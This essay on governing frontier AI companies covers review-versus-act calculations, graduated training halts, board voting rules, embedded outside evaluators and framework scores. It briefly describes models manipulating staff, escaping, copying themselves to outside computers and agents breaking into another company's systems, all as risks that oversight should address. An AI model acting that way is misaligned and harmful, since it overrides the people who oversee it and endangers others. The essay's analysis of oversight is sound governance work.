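Suppose a board is considering a drastic step that is equally likely to be worth +20 or −10 units. A review would reveal which, but would use up 1 unit. If the answer is −10, the board does nothing and loses only that 1 unit.

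acting now = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5

reviewing first = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 9

The review is worth having even though acting at once has a positive expected value. But the opportunity may disappear while the board waits. If the chance of that is q, reviewing first is better when

(1 − q) × 10 − 1 > 5, which means q < 40%

So directors who say there is no time to check are making a claim about q, and their colleagues can ask them to defend it. In 2023 Sutskever feared that Altman would make the board's discussions disappear if he learned of them. With these payoffs, acting without an investigation would have been justified only if investigating had more than a 40% chance of leading to that outcome.

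A real review can be wrong. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, reviewing first is worth 6 instead of 9, and beats acting now only if q is below about 14%. If it is right less than about 73% of the time, the board should skip it even if waiting is safe. That threshold depends on the payoffs. If the bad outcome were −20 instead of −10, acting now would be worth nothing on average, and even a fairly poor review would be worth doing.

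The board may also be able to act provisionally. Suppose it can take the step now and reverse it, at a loss of 2, if the perfect review later goes against it. This option is worth 8, which is slightly less than waiting for the review when waiting is safe, but more than waiting when q is above 10%. A reversible halt therefore gives the board most of the benefit of checking without the risk of acting too late.

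The same approach puts a limit on how long a study of the six-month delay should take. The study described earlier was right 60% of the time and was worth $5.4 billion if it did not hold up the launch. If it does hold up the launch, and a delay's costs and effects build up evenly over time, the study is worth doing only if it takes less than about nine weeks. After that, the expected loss from holding back a product that the study clears is greater than the gain.

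### Short halts and harder votes

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a procedure that makes it easier to halt a training run briefly than for a long time. Anyone on the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can order a halt. A designated colleague carries out the order and stays away from the model so that it cannot manipulate them. The person who requested the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board a few hours later. The board then decides whether to resume training.

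Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production line pull a cord that stops the line while someone deals with a problem. At an AI project, a saboteur could abuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage. Staff could instead request a halt and have someone review the request quickly, but this could be too slow if a dangerous system can escape within minutes.

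She would require a supermajority of the board to resume training after a pause, or to let the project start using a new model internally. This reverses the usual proposal to restrain a drastic board, because it treats the launch as the drastic step. Her principle covers both launches and halts, since either can be irreversible. The table applies the principle to a company with seven directors, using illustrative voting rules.

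| Step | How far the company can undo it | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run for an hour | Almost completely | Any member of technical staff |
| Holding a product for two weeks during a review | All but two weeks' revenue | Three directors |
| Delaying the product for six months | It can end the delay early | Four directors |
| Dismissing the chief executive because of the risk | Hardly at all once staff and investors take sides | Five directors, after an investigation |
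| Publishing a model for anyone to copy | Not at all | Five directors, after an outside review |
| Letting the company fail | Not at all | Six directors |

At the rate assumed for the six-month delay, the two-week hold would cost about $770 million. That is a lot for a minority of the board to impose, but if the advisers are right, it is less than 1% of the delay's expected benefit.

The supermajority for dismissing a chief executive is the most debatable of these rules. Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Altman, just short of that proportion. The rule would have protected OpenAI from a badly prepared dismissal, but it would also protect a chief executive who was misleading the directors about safety, and boards already rarely dismiss chief executives. Requiring an investigation and keeping a simple majority may be the better compromise.

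### Who answers for the decision?

Voting rules don't show whether anyone examined the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would list who made the decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary, but the challengers' names would stay with an independent supervisor so that junior staff could object safely.

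For the six-month delay, one director would have to sign her name to the claim that rivals would not simply take over the market. She would probably ask harder questions than a committee whose members share the blame. But too much personal exposure also distorts decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A director might likewise choose whatever is easiest to defend, which in most companies is the plan already agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge her by the evidence she had and how she answered objections, not by the outcome. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the proposal.

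A good record still depends on what the board is told. Most directors work part-time and get their information from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It would look for weaknesses in how the company manages risk and could receive warnings from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that the team would slow the company down, that managers could capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors are skilled enough to notice problems.

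A company could also set up a separate ethics board. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider letting the board veto or delay releases. They also describe how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

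Companies have long let outsiders test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own controls, which testing the model doesn't reveal. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says pre-release tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face.

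In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

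METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the danger from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They wrote the review before METR had inside access and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and they say its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

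For the other review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A board most needs this sort of finding from outsiders, because a company should not be the only judge of whether its models have crossed a threshold on which its procedures depend.

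OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers will know what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

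Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, found no AI company that had said who outside the company could block its actions. They propose turning evaluators into supervisors, paid from a common fund so that no company pays its own supervisor directly. A supervisor could block a short published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. Until evaluators have that power, they can only give directors better evidence, which the directors can ignore. Still, if a published review contradicts the company,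 the directors will find it harder to say that they did not know.

### What company frameworks require

AI companies' published safety frameworks contain few of these procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. OpenAI scored 35% and Google DeepMind 12%.

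| Commitment in the framework | Highest score | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | Two companies at 10% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Nine at 10% or below |
| An executive in charge of risk | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven at 0% |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All twelve at 0% |

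Most of the companies have therefore written down how they decide, but not who checks the decision. They cannot easily say that better governance is impractical, because a company that copied the best commitment on each governance criterion would score 75%.

The scores measure what companies promise, so a careful company with a vague document scores lower than a careless one with a detailed document. The scores also predate several changes. Stelling and colleagues assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its promise to pause, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet brought evaluators inside the company. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance with 38%.

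### Can procedure become an excuse?

People who want to avoid a halt can usually do so without arguing against it, by asking for another study and then for an audit of the study while the product launches. Each request may be reasonable, but together they can keep the board from ever acting. Strong powers do not prevent this. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

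One proposal is to set a time limit on each stage of reviewing a concern and require supervisors to record their decisions not to act as well as their decisions to intervene. Deadlines help, but they do not determine what happens if the evidence is still unclear when time runs out.

The effect of a slow safety review depends on what the company does while it waits. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, the technical team must show that a model is safe before the model can move to the next stage, so a slow review prolongs the halt. She thinks a convincing case may be impossible for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If the company launches the product during the review, a slow review helps those who want to launch.

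If nobody can prove that a model is safe, her rule could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for, and people who would have benefited from the model would lose out. A board could instead choose whichever course is easier to reverse while it investigates. For an unreleased model, that usually means holding it back, since the company can launch later but may not be able to undo the harm from a launch. For a chief executive, it usually means keeping him in the job or putting him on leave for a few weeks, unless he could use that time to do serious damage. When the deadline comes, the directors have to vote on the evidence they have.

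### Acting beyond legal authority

The hardest case is a director or employee who believes that only an unlawful act would prevent a catastrophe. She might sabotage a data centre or defy a court that has ordered the company to release its product. Such an act fails the test of authority by definition, and it will probably fail most of the other tests. She cannot ask an auditor to check her estimate without revealing the plan. Her colleagues, the police and the courts will respond in ways she cannot control, and if she is wrong, she may discredit everyone who shares her concern.

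She also has lawful options. A director can vote against a launch, record her reasons, resign, or take her concerns to a regulator. An employee can refuse to take part. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this right doesn't protect workers who stop other people's work.

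Whistleblowing law could also protect more people. US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an employee who fears a catastrophe of uncertain probability might struggle to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. If lawmakers adopted it, fewer people would have to choose between staying silent and breaking the law.

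These options can still be too slow. Suppose an engineer sees a dangerous model copying itself to outside computers and can stop it by cutting the power, which company rules forbid. Most people would want her to do it, because the danger is visible and immediate, the act is small, and others can check within the hour whether she was right. A policy of graduated halts, under which any employee can order a short one, would give her the authority to act and remove many of the cases in which someone would have to break a rule.

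A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is different because nobody can observe it, before or afterwards, and a danger spread over years leaves time to persuade other people. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since any one employee who overestimates the danger could commit the sabotage alone. Breaking the law may be right in rare cases where the board and the regulators have both failed, but no company can write a rule that identifies those cases in advance. Someone who believes she is in such a case should at least act openly and accept the legal consequences, because other people can then examine her evidence and undo what she did if she was wrong.
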